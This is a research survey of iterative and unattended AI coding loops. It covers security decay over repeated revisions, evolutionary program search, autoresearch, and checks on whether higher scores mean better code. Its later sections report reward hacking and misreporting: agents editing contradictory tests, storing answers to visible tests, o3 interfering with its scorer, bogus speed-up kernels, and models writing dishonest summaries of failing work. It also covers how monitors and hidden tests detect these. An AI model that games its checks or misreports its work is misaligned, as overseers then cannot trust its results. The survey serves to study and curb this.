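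The wording of the prompt affected whether the edits tapered off. When the prompt emphasized naming, renaming still accounted for about 20% of lines in the later rounds, and names sometimes changed back and forth. This resembles the endless bug-fixing described above, since a prompt that implies a fault can lead the model to keep finding one.

The experiment measured how much the code changed and whether the changes stopped. It did not test which version programmers could understand faster, so it doesn't show whether round five was better than round one or the original. Refactoring occasionally broke the programs, and each extra round added to that risk. GPT-5.1's training data may well have included the files, but in a smaller follow-up with unfamiliar code, the code also tended to stabilize.

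### Security over ten rounds

Code can become less secure while still passing its tests. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten short C and Java programs that scanning tools and expert reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of prompt, with no human intervention between rounds, which produced 400 versions.

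| What the prompts asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Greater efficiency | 124 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain of efficiency prompts, GPT-4o removed a check on the size of a memory request in round one. By round seven it had written its own memory manager, which could use memory after releasing it. Each change was in line with the prompts, but the loop had no safeguard for properties they didn't mention, such as memory safety.

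Prompts about security helped at first. Of the rounds that used them, 27% left the code safer overall, and most of these were among the first three. They added missing checks and fixed simple mistakes. Later rounds tended to add layers of encryption or validation that did not fit together properly, and the programs still ended worse than they began.

Vulnerabilities increased along with complexity, so part of the increase may be because larger programs have more places for faults. A person who added the same features over ten rounds would also introduce vulnerabilities, but the experiment did not include that comparison. Scanners also raise more false alarms when there is more code to scan, although the researchers reviewed the code by hand too. The paper's best-known figure, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, appears only in the abstract. It is hard to interpret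 because the original programs had no vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase cannot be calculated from zero.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 programs averaging 124 lines. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the revision chains had more scanner warnings than at the start. Among chains with security prompts, the figure was 28.6%. The percentages for separate prompts are best read as approximate, because they do not correspond to whole numbers of the 24 chains in each group.

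They then tested three other models, counting only severe warnings, so the results are not comparable with GPT-4o's. With GPT-5-Nano, 10.5% of chains got worse, compared with 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. But the average number of severe warnings per program changed little, rising by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, staying the same for Claude and falling by 0.13 for DeepSeek. These models made some programs worse and others better, a much milder result than a steady decline.

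A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the code for reliability problems such as unfinished functions. It found more problems at the end than at the start in 42.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains, but the average number of problems fell slightly. If a reviewer's counts vary between readings, many programs will appear to get worse even when nothing has changed, so the 42.5% cannot all be counted as damage.

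### Trying to prevent the decline

A simple defence is to scan every new version and reject it if it has new warnings. With GPT-5-Nano, this eliminated the decline in security as measured by the scanner. However, the reviewing model found more hidden security weaknesses at the end than at the start in 20.8% of chains, compared with 12.5% without the defence. In one case, the model revising the code was asked to simplify it and deleted a function that checked user input, a change that no scanner rule covered.

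Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan may lead the model to attempt larger and riskier changes. But if each percentage covers 96 chains, the difference is 20 chains against 12, which could be due to chance. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that a scanner does not prevent damage it has no rules for.

The researchers' own system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, first searches the code for functions and checks that seem to protect it, such as input validation or permission checks. A new version must keep these elements, pass the tests, add no new severe warnings and stay within a limit on the size of the change. When the system rejects a version, it records a short lesson for later attempts. With these measures, hidden weaknesses increased in only 2.1% of chains. The lessons also raised the success rate of retries from 23% to 53%.

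With its protections, the system completed 77% of the requested changes, while the unprotected loop completed all of them. The reviewer's low figure is partly due to the choice of measure, because the reviewer looked for missing defensive code and the system forbids the model to remove such code, even where it may have become redundant. Still, the approach directly addresses the fault that both security experiments exposed. It turns an unstated requirement into something a program can check, and the researchers supplied most of that specification in advance as a library of protective patterns.

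### What stronger models change

A stronger model usually starts from a higher score and may also repair more of its failures. In Arimbur's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B eventually repaired 30% of its failures, Llama 3.3 70B 61% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%. But Qwen3 32B, which had the best first-attempt score, repaired only eight of its 20 failures (40%). Writing correct code and repairing incorrect code seem to be partly separate skills. For all seven models, the first repair brought the largest gain.

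*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* gives the clearest sign that the shape of the curve can change. It compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with two models that do not, using the 32 LeetCode problems that all four had failed most often. The models without reasoning levelled off after one or two rounds, while the reasoning models kept improving over most of the ten rounds. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of these problems in Python on its first attempt, but it solved about 69% within ten rounds in trial runs with the best settings.

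That improvement is exaggerated because the researchers chose problems the models had already failed. The models would probably have solved some of them on a fresh attempt, and the experiment did not measure how many. After each failure, the model also saw another case from the tests used for grading. Neither the selection nor the revealed test cases explain why the reasoning models kept improving for longer than the others. A model probably keeps improving as long as some of the problems it has failed are difficult for it but still solvable. On easy exercises, a strong model solves those within a round or two.

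All the models in these experiments were about a year old or more by December 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The effects of the experimental design depend less on the model. A newer model will still seem never to make code worse if the loop stops at its first success, and it will still have to guess which properties of the code matter if it is only asked to improve it.

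Success rates change more with the move from short exercises to real software than with another round of repair. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building*, collected 268 software packages that built successfully on one type of processor and failed on another. Models had up to three rounds to make each package build and received the new log after every failure. The failures could lie in source code, build scripts or missing dependencies, so the model first had to work out which part to revise. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5 repaired 63% of the packages moving in one direction between the processor types and 30% in the other. In the first direction, GPT-5-mini repaired 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than 10%.

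## Unattended search against an automatic score

A loop that tries to raise an automatic score can keep going, whereas the repair loops described so far stopped once a program passed its tests. Such loops have improved code over hundreds and sometimes thousands of rounds.

### Evolutionary program search

One programming contest asked for a program that plans the patrol route of a camera car. Nobody knows the best possible route, but a computer can score any proposed route, so there is always a reason to try another version. Evolutionary program search works on such problems as follows:

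1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that runs any candidate and returns its score, and usually a simple starting program. The starting program is the first member of a pool.
2. The harness picks a parent from the pool. High scorers have a better chance, but most systems also pick some weaker or unusual programs, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.
3. The harness puts the parent's code and score into a prompt, often with a few other programs from the pool, and the model writes a changed version.
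4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The harness adds the program to the pool if it scores well or differs enough from the others, drops some weaker programs, and returns to step 2.

The pool can help the search escape local optima, because a weaker version can stay in it and later become the parent of a better one.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, established the method on mathematical problems. The company's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies it to many kinds of scientific and engineering problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the model itself doesn't change during the search. That paper used OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*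 (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists other results, including improved bounds in combinatorics, better ways to pack shapes, and new rules for compilers and schedulers.

The person's main contribution is the evaluator, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the core of the problem. Because the score comes from running the program, the search discards a plausible but wrong idea from the model after one trial.

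*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a single AlphaEvolve run of about 2,500 candidate designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The early designs were small variations on a known one, while the last had complicated gating and regularization. The measure that guided the search fell sharply near the start, but the evolved designs improved on the starting design by less on separate test data than on that measure.

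### How much the pool adds

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested whether the pool is worth the tokens it uses. They ran several kinds of search on 40 contest problems, each with the same budget of 600,000 Claude Sonnet 4.6 tokens per problem (about four dollars' worth). Each search received its results on five public test cases, and they scored its final program on hidden ones.

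| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh programs, never revised | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, which keeps a pool | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE, which revises the best program in a tree of drafts | 47 | 1,429 |
| Short chains of revisions, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve, short chains that build on the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

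The short chains did best, and the difference between the two kinds of short chain is too small to be meaningful. ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because other programs from its pool filled almost half of each prompt. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. In a separate comparison, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both kinds of short chain.

Xu and colleagues used their own adaptations of the pool-based systems, and a pool may help more with a larger budget. On a ten-problem subset, the most elaborate version of ALE-Agent scored 1,879 at about $100 per problem, well above anything the researchers achieved for $4. Still, their results suggest that most of the gain comes from revising programs against a score, and that the evolutionary components add little at small budgets.

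In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found that repair was barely better than fresh attempts, and sometimes worse, but here revision had a clear lead. The models are much newer, but the kind of score probably matters too. A pass/fail test scores a nearly correct program the same as a hopeless one, while a score based on route length shows a 2% improvement that the next round can build on. However, the lead was clear only on these 40 problems. On two other sets of tasks, it was small enough to be due to chance.

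Newer systems give the model more of the work. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), persistent agents design and run experiments as part of the evolutionary search. The best-known loop of 2026, by contrast, did not use a pool of candidates.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch in March 2026. It uses an AI agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and it stays fixed during the run. The second is the training script, the only file the agent edits. The third is a page of plain-text instructions, which a person edits.

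In each round, the agent changes the training script and trains a model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then measures the loss, or how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. The agent keeps the change if the loss is lower and otherwise goes back to the previous version. According to Karpathy's launch post, quoted in Garry's List, the agent saves each better version as a commit, a recorded change that anyone can inspect or undo.

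The fixed time makes very different changes comparable. A larger network may learn more from each example but get through fewer examples in five minutes, and the final loss shows whether it did better overall. The time limit also allows at most 12 experiments an hour.

In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, VentureBeat reported. Part of that gain came from changes from an earlier session, which the agent reapplied at the start. Karpathy then left an agent to work on a slightly different model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped and carried over to larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The agent found oversights in code that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned.

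About 3% of the changes helped, the same rate as in the earlier example of a loop that needs a very accurate score. One user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, meaning the agent would find settings that happened to suit that text. The 20 changes also worked on larger models, which is some evidence that they were not just lucky fits, though a test on fresh text would be stronger evidence.

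### Making existing software faster

The method also works on ordinary software that can be timed and tested. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, an open-source program he created in 2005 that fills web page templates with data. A script ran the project's 974 unit tests and a speed benchmark. According to Willison (2026), about 120 experiments led to 93 commits. Liquid became 53% faster at reading and rendering templates, and it allocated memory 61% less often.

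Most of the changes were small. One replaced a general pattern search with a search for a single byte, which cut reading time by about 12%. Another stored the text forms of the numbers from 0 to 999, so Liquid no longer had to rebuild them. The figures come from Lütke's pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, so they describe the proposed version, not a released one.

Lütke's loop appears to have kept about three quarters of its experiments, compared with 3% for autoresearch. The counts aren't fully comparable, since Karpathy's 20 changes also had to work on larger models. But Liquid's code still contained dozens of small savings that nobody had taken the time to find, even though hundreds of people had worked on it over 20 years.

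Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, reports larger gains. In January 2025 he had repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "write better code", and the program became faster but gained many useless features. By September 2026, agents were using Rust, a language suited to fast programs, to write libraries that ran 2 to 20 times as fast as leading alternatives, depending on the field.

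The instructions made a large difference. When Woolf first told Claude Opus 4.5 to continue until the library was as fast as it could be, the agent adjusted a few settings and stopped. He then told it to measure a baseline and make every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast. It reached that target and kept improving the code. A definite target may help because the agent can check whether it has finished instead of deciding for itself that the code is fast enough.

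Woolf also barred the agent from altering the benchmarks or using Rust's `unsafe` code, which bypasses some of the compiler's memory checks. The benchmarks covered both small and large inputs, because a change that speeds up one can slow down the other. The tool that ran them also tested whether each difference in speed was larger than the random variation in timing. In Woolf's usual routine, the agent must also bring its output as close as possible to that of an established library, which catches a program that is fast because it skips part of the work.

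Woolf left each of his later runs unattended, but he chose the algorithms, wrote each new prompt and suggested some of the early optimisations. The speed-ups are therefore evidence of what a loop can do between a person's decisions, but much weaker evidence that it could have run the whole project.

GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors, suit this kind of loop especially well. Pelleriti and colleagues describe kernel optimisation as a particularly active area because running time gives a direct score. A kernel usually computes a fixed mathematical function, so the loop can also check each new kernel's output against that of a slow but trusted version. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover have both sped up kernels, and TTT-Discover also trains the model during the search.

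Speed alone is a risky target when the program is allowed to change its output. Willison describes a project in which Dan Woods had Claude run 90 experiments to fit a 209-gigabyte language model onto a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. The first result produced more than 5.5 tokens a second, partly by storing most of the model's numbers in two bits each. The loop measured speed precisely but had only limited tests of output quality, and Woods later found that this version could no longer call tools properly. A four-bit version could call them properly and ran at 4.36 tokens a second.

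### When the gains flatten

Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 evolutionary runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems on 16 tasks. Scores typically followed a "jackpot-then-flat" curve, with a few large jumps separated by long stretches without progress. The typical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through on mathematical tasks and about halfway through on contest problems. The best program typically had only four to six ancestors, so most rounds did not contribute to it directly.

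Some of the wasted effort was repetition. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Many added lines are short and common, so some repeats are harmless, but the growth suggests that the model was increasingly returning to code it had already tried.

A loop may also keep refining its first idea. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a file compressor in ten rounds, which cost about $4 each. The score was the total size of the compressed files, and each file had to come back unchanged within a time limit. In round one the model wrote a version of LZSS, a well-known method that replaces repeated text with references to earlier copies. All nine later rounds extended that method. Smith cleared the model's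 memory before each round and asked it to improve the existing code, which probably encouraged it to keep the same approach. He approved every plan unchanged and later thought stepping in a few times would have helped.

Some loops never produce a first version worth refining. In *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to control simulated cars, robots and other machines. Each agent had 128 trial runs per task, and the researchers graded the programs on hidden cases. On a task that required a two-legged robot to walk, GPT-5.5 scored 249, while Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all finished below zero. These three made many changes, but adjusting numbers in a program cannot help much until the robot can walk. Each agent went through the whole process only once per task, so luck may explain part of the gap.

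In FlashEvolve, restarting a stalled chain made the model more likely to switch to a different type of algorithm but did not measurably improve the final score. FlashEvolve abandoned a chain after a few rounds without progress and, if the chain had not beaten the best program so far, asked for a substantially different algorithm. The next program used a different type of algorithm in 86% of these restarts, compared with 66% when the model continued from the best program.

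### What restarted a long search

The longest published records come from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. One track fixes the model and the data but lets contestants change the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model during training) and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a set loss. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements from the speedrun, even with detailed hints.

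*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code completed about 10,000 training runs. The best public record at the start was 3,225 training steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Claude's best results in its three main sessions were 3,100, 3,040 and 2,930 steps, and Codex finished at 2,950. People had meanwhile reached 2,990.

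The researchers also ran a session in which every idea had to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Progress resumed when the agents could build on earlier work. Claude's final version relied on Contra-Muon, a method published by a human contestant. Claude found the method only because the researchers restarted it after it had stopped, and it then read the competition's latest submissions. The agents also tended to keep adding components, and one thorough round of pruning saved about 20 steps.

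The researchers intervened about 100 times. Most interventions only checked on progress, but some corrected rule violations or moved an agent away from a method it had spent too long on. An important early one told the agents to keep going after they had beaten the existing record. Claude stopped and waited for instructions for about 22 hours of its first session, while Codex kept running but sometimes tested the same few settings for hours. The new record is good evidence that agents can search for a long time, but not that they could have reached it without human help.

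A later experiment removed much of this help. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, 18 models made 153 runs without internet access. The best run came from Claude Fable 5, which started from 3,290 steps and reached 2,726 after almost nine days. The human record was 2,600, so the agent closed 82% of the gap. It cut 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next seven and a half days or so, an average of fewer than 40 a day.

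The strongest agents resumed improving by revisiting old results. When the training recipe changed, they retested ideas that had failed and removed parts that no longer helped. One late retest saved 31 steps. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which is how a search gets past a local optimum. Weaker agents often rejected a whole family of ideas after one bad result or a crash caused by their own bug.

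These figures come from selected runs, because the researchers usually started at least three per model and continued the most promising one after a day. By then, two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gain of 564 steps is far larger than that.

### Tuning and new design

Fortune (2026) reported that some critics of autoresearch said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older set of methods for automating the design and tuning of machine-learning systems. In reply to similar criticism, Karpathy said that an agent can change any part of the code and learn as it goes. But he accepted that, without more specific instructions, the agent defaulted to something like parameter tuning, which adjusts numbers and leaves the program's structure unchanged.

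The evolutionary runs support both sides. Pelleriti and colleagues used a model to label every edit, and tuning was the most common type. Rarer edits, such as using an outside library, making the code more efficient or changing its overall structure, were the most likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 1.5 times the usual odds for structural changes and 3.6 times for outside libraries. However, the library figure rests on 104 edits and on the one label that the model did not apply reliably.

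They then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing which settings to try next. With 24 evaluations, this matched or beat the run's final score for 13 of 15 programs. In one run, 100 rounds of evolution had reached 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886. The model had still written the programs being tuned, so for problems of this kind it would make sense to use the model to find a structure and then tune the numbers with a method that needs much less computation.

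Other tasks need more than tuning. In EvoPolicyGym, some programs had to recognise a road from raw pixels or plan a way through locked doors. On these tasks, 41% of GPT-5.5's structural changes and 48% of Claude Opus 4.7's produced a new best program, compared with 3% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 132 changes. The four agents differed much less on tasks that mainly required tuning. Liquid's gains also came from rewriting code, although every technique was familiar.

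A design that an agent adds to a program may already be known in the field. When Karpathy later told his agent to look for ideas in another public speedrun project, training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, partly because of changes to the network's structure that the agent found there. Prime Intellect's August experiment produced no fundamentally new method either, even though its agents had to find improvements without looking anything up. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the competition, which rewards many small gains. New mathematical bounds are a clearer case of novelty, because the result is new regardless of which edits produced it.

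### Conditions that favour an unattended loop

The successful loops had several conditions in common:

| Condition | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap evaluation | Good changes can be rare, so the loop needs many trials | Five-minute training runs in autoresearch |
| A trusted number | The loop keeps whatever raises the score | Hidden test cases in EvoPolicyGym |
| Reversible changes | A bad idea costs one trial | A commit for each accepted version |
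| A small editable area | The agent cannot alter the score, and faults are easier to trace | One training script |
| Tests of existing behaviour | Speed gains do not come from broken features | Liquid's 974 unit tests |
| A definite instruction to continue | Agents may otherwise stop early | Woolf's 1.2-times target |

A trustworthy score is the hardest part to provide. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, a record counted only if eight training runs, with random seeds the agent could not change, had an average loss below 3.27859. This was slightly stricter than the nominal target of 3.28 and left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck alone. Earlier agents had exploited looser rules.

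Even a valid score can be misleading if the loop uses too few test cases. When Pelleriti and colleagues regraded contest programs on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's apparent improvement gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

The choice of score also determines what the agent will neglect. Smith divided the total compressed size by the total original size, so the largest file, at about 150 megabytes, counted 150 times as much as a one-megabyte file. Averaging the percentage savings for each file would have given every file equal weight and could have led the agent to a different compressor.

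People provided most of these conditions, but agents can take over part of the measuring. Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much the loss varied between identical runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation for itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a run with the same seed gave a slightly different loss. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller gains without extra compute. The agents had improved the measure they used to choose changes, but the researchers still controlled the final test.

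## Whether a higher score means better code

Researchers have checked whether code that scores well is better code by showing test-passing code to experienced programmers or grading it again with hidden tests.

### What reviewers found in code that passed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two kinds of verdict in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks alone, without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed those tests in 38% of runs.

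METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into its project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task. Four is a very small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. But the agent never saw the tests and couldn't have tailored its code to them, so the problem was that the tests covered only part of what the projects require.

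METR (2026) examined this question by having maintainers review fixes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with automated tests for checking a proposed fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which fixes came from models and which from people.

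The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. The gap was 35 points before the adjustment. Even after it, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

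Some rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem, despite passing the tests. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing fixes that didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

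METR checked whether the low acceptance rate for human fixes meant that the maintainers were just hard to please. It applied a looser standard, counting any fix that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models still scored roughly half as well as they had on the automatic tests.

The comparison with people is less fair, because human contributors usually revise their work after comments and the models had a single attempt. METR expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the tests than about the limits of the models. In the filter formula, the tests had a high *f* but also a high *s*. When maintainers reviewed rejected fixes for 27 of the problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

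Other tests may reject good work more often. OpenAI found that tests written for one particular change can be so strict that they fail a correct solution written another way. SWE-bench Verified has also become much less useful for measuring new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training, and recommended a newer benchmark.

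### Scores that rise without the intended improvement

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without making the improvement the score is supposed to measure. The best-known case involves GPU kernels, even though a program can check both their speed and their output. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels and combine the best ones. Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that the kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It also reported that an outside user had examined the kernels and found that some were bogus.

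Sakana said in a correction, which Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system could also find other exploits. The company apologised, strengthened its checks and began revising its results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar problem in a public set of kernel-writing tasks, where some models submitted kernels that the program never used. The lab made its tests more robust and published guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

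Even a genuinely faster kernel may not speed up the larger program. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave three models from late 2025 a hundred steps to speed up each of 43 kernels. The loop timed each kernel on its own, and the researchers then tested it in a full training run. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel's own time improved but training got no faster. The gap between the success rate on the loop's measure and the success rate in training grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. On ten programming-contest problems, 46.8% of the optimisations raised the score on the visible cases but not on the full hidden set.

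The researchers count all such cases as reward hacking. That would include a real improvement to a kernel that takes up too little of the training time to matter, so the figures overstate how often the models cheated. Still, the later steps mostly improved the wrong measure for someone who wants faster training.

The same team then tested whole programs in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Agents wrote 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The reference programs passed both sets of tests.

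Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under each of three search methods, including autoresearch's rule of keeping the best version so far. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably reduce the gap.

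In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of those but 0% of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, which Zhao and colleagues also count as reward hacking. A person who wrote a program one test at a time might make the same mistake, but the study had no human programmers for comparison.

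A test suite can also omit a whole kind of behaviour. Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 built outside this experiment, passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid. Zhao and colleagues found that it also accepted several kinds of invalid program. It scored 14.5 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, while the median gap for unattended agents on the same task was 55 points. The researchers describe this compiler as human-guided, but 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite it had been built to pass, so the comparison is weak evidence that guidance helps.

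### Tests that no honest program can pass

A passing test usually can't show whether a model would cheat, because an honest solution also passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests from two existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so that no honest solution could pass. For example, a test might require an answer of 5 where the specification implied 4. They told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. Any agent whose program passed had therefore broken the instructions.

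GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9% of short contest problems with one wrong expected answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by METR in which models such as OpenAI's o3 interfered with the program that scored them.

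These rates suggest what may happen when a loop contains a faulty test and the agent must keep trying to pass it. Real projects do contain faulty tests, and nobody would notice them in an unattended loop. The rates do not mean that GPT-5 cheats on most ordinary tasks, where it can often succeed honestly.

Several changes to the set-up reduced cheating:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
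|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | o3, contest problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | GPT-5, real software | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, real software | 55% | 50% |
| An option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5, real software | 54% | 9% |
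| An option to hand the task to a person | o3, real software | 49% | 12% |

All these tasks had contradictory tests. The loosest instructions told the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test, so some of the cheating may have come from an impossible request. The option to hand the task over to a person worked much less well with Claude Opus 4.1 than with the two OpenAI models. It also makes the loop slightly less automatic, since someone has to decide what the specification should have been.

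Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop a model from writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

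When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the solvable software tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Cheating also rose from 33% to 38% on the contradictory tasks, where a model that has run out of honest approaches still has attempts left.

### Better tests and separate judges

To address faults that a visible test suite misses, Zhao and colleagues showed agents additional tests that combined features. On one database task, the difference between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. An agent can learn from a better test that two features do not work together, but it still has to be able to fix them.

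Asking the model to look for its own reward hacking was no more dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the model sometimes paused to review its earlier changes and judge whether it was exploiting the score. Two of the four versions of this review reduced hacking on kernels from 78.5% to about 60%, and the other two didn't help. On contest problems, the version that had worked best on kernels raised hacking from 44.1% to 64.8%.

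A separate model can instead read the record of a run to check for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on real software, where the code is more complex.

Another approach is to use one score to guide the work and another to select the winner. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) did this while repeatedly revising an agent's harness. Later agents hacked less on a set of kernel tasks that were not used to select them, although nobody had selected for less hacking. The researchers could not tell which harness changes had caused the decline.

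### What has improved in newer models

Stronger models had smaller differences between visible and hidden scores in *SpecBench*, but more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*. These results are compatible. The difference in *SpecBench* depends mostly on whether a model can build features that work together, which greater skill directly improves. Cheating in *ImpossibleBench* depends mostly on what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, and greater skill does not directly improve that.

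Misleading reports of unfinished work have become much rarer. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test in which Claude models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Honest summaries are important for unattended work because the summary may be the first thing a person reads on returning.

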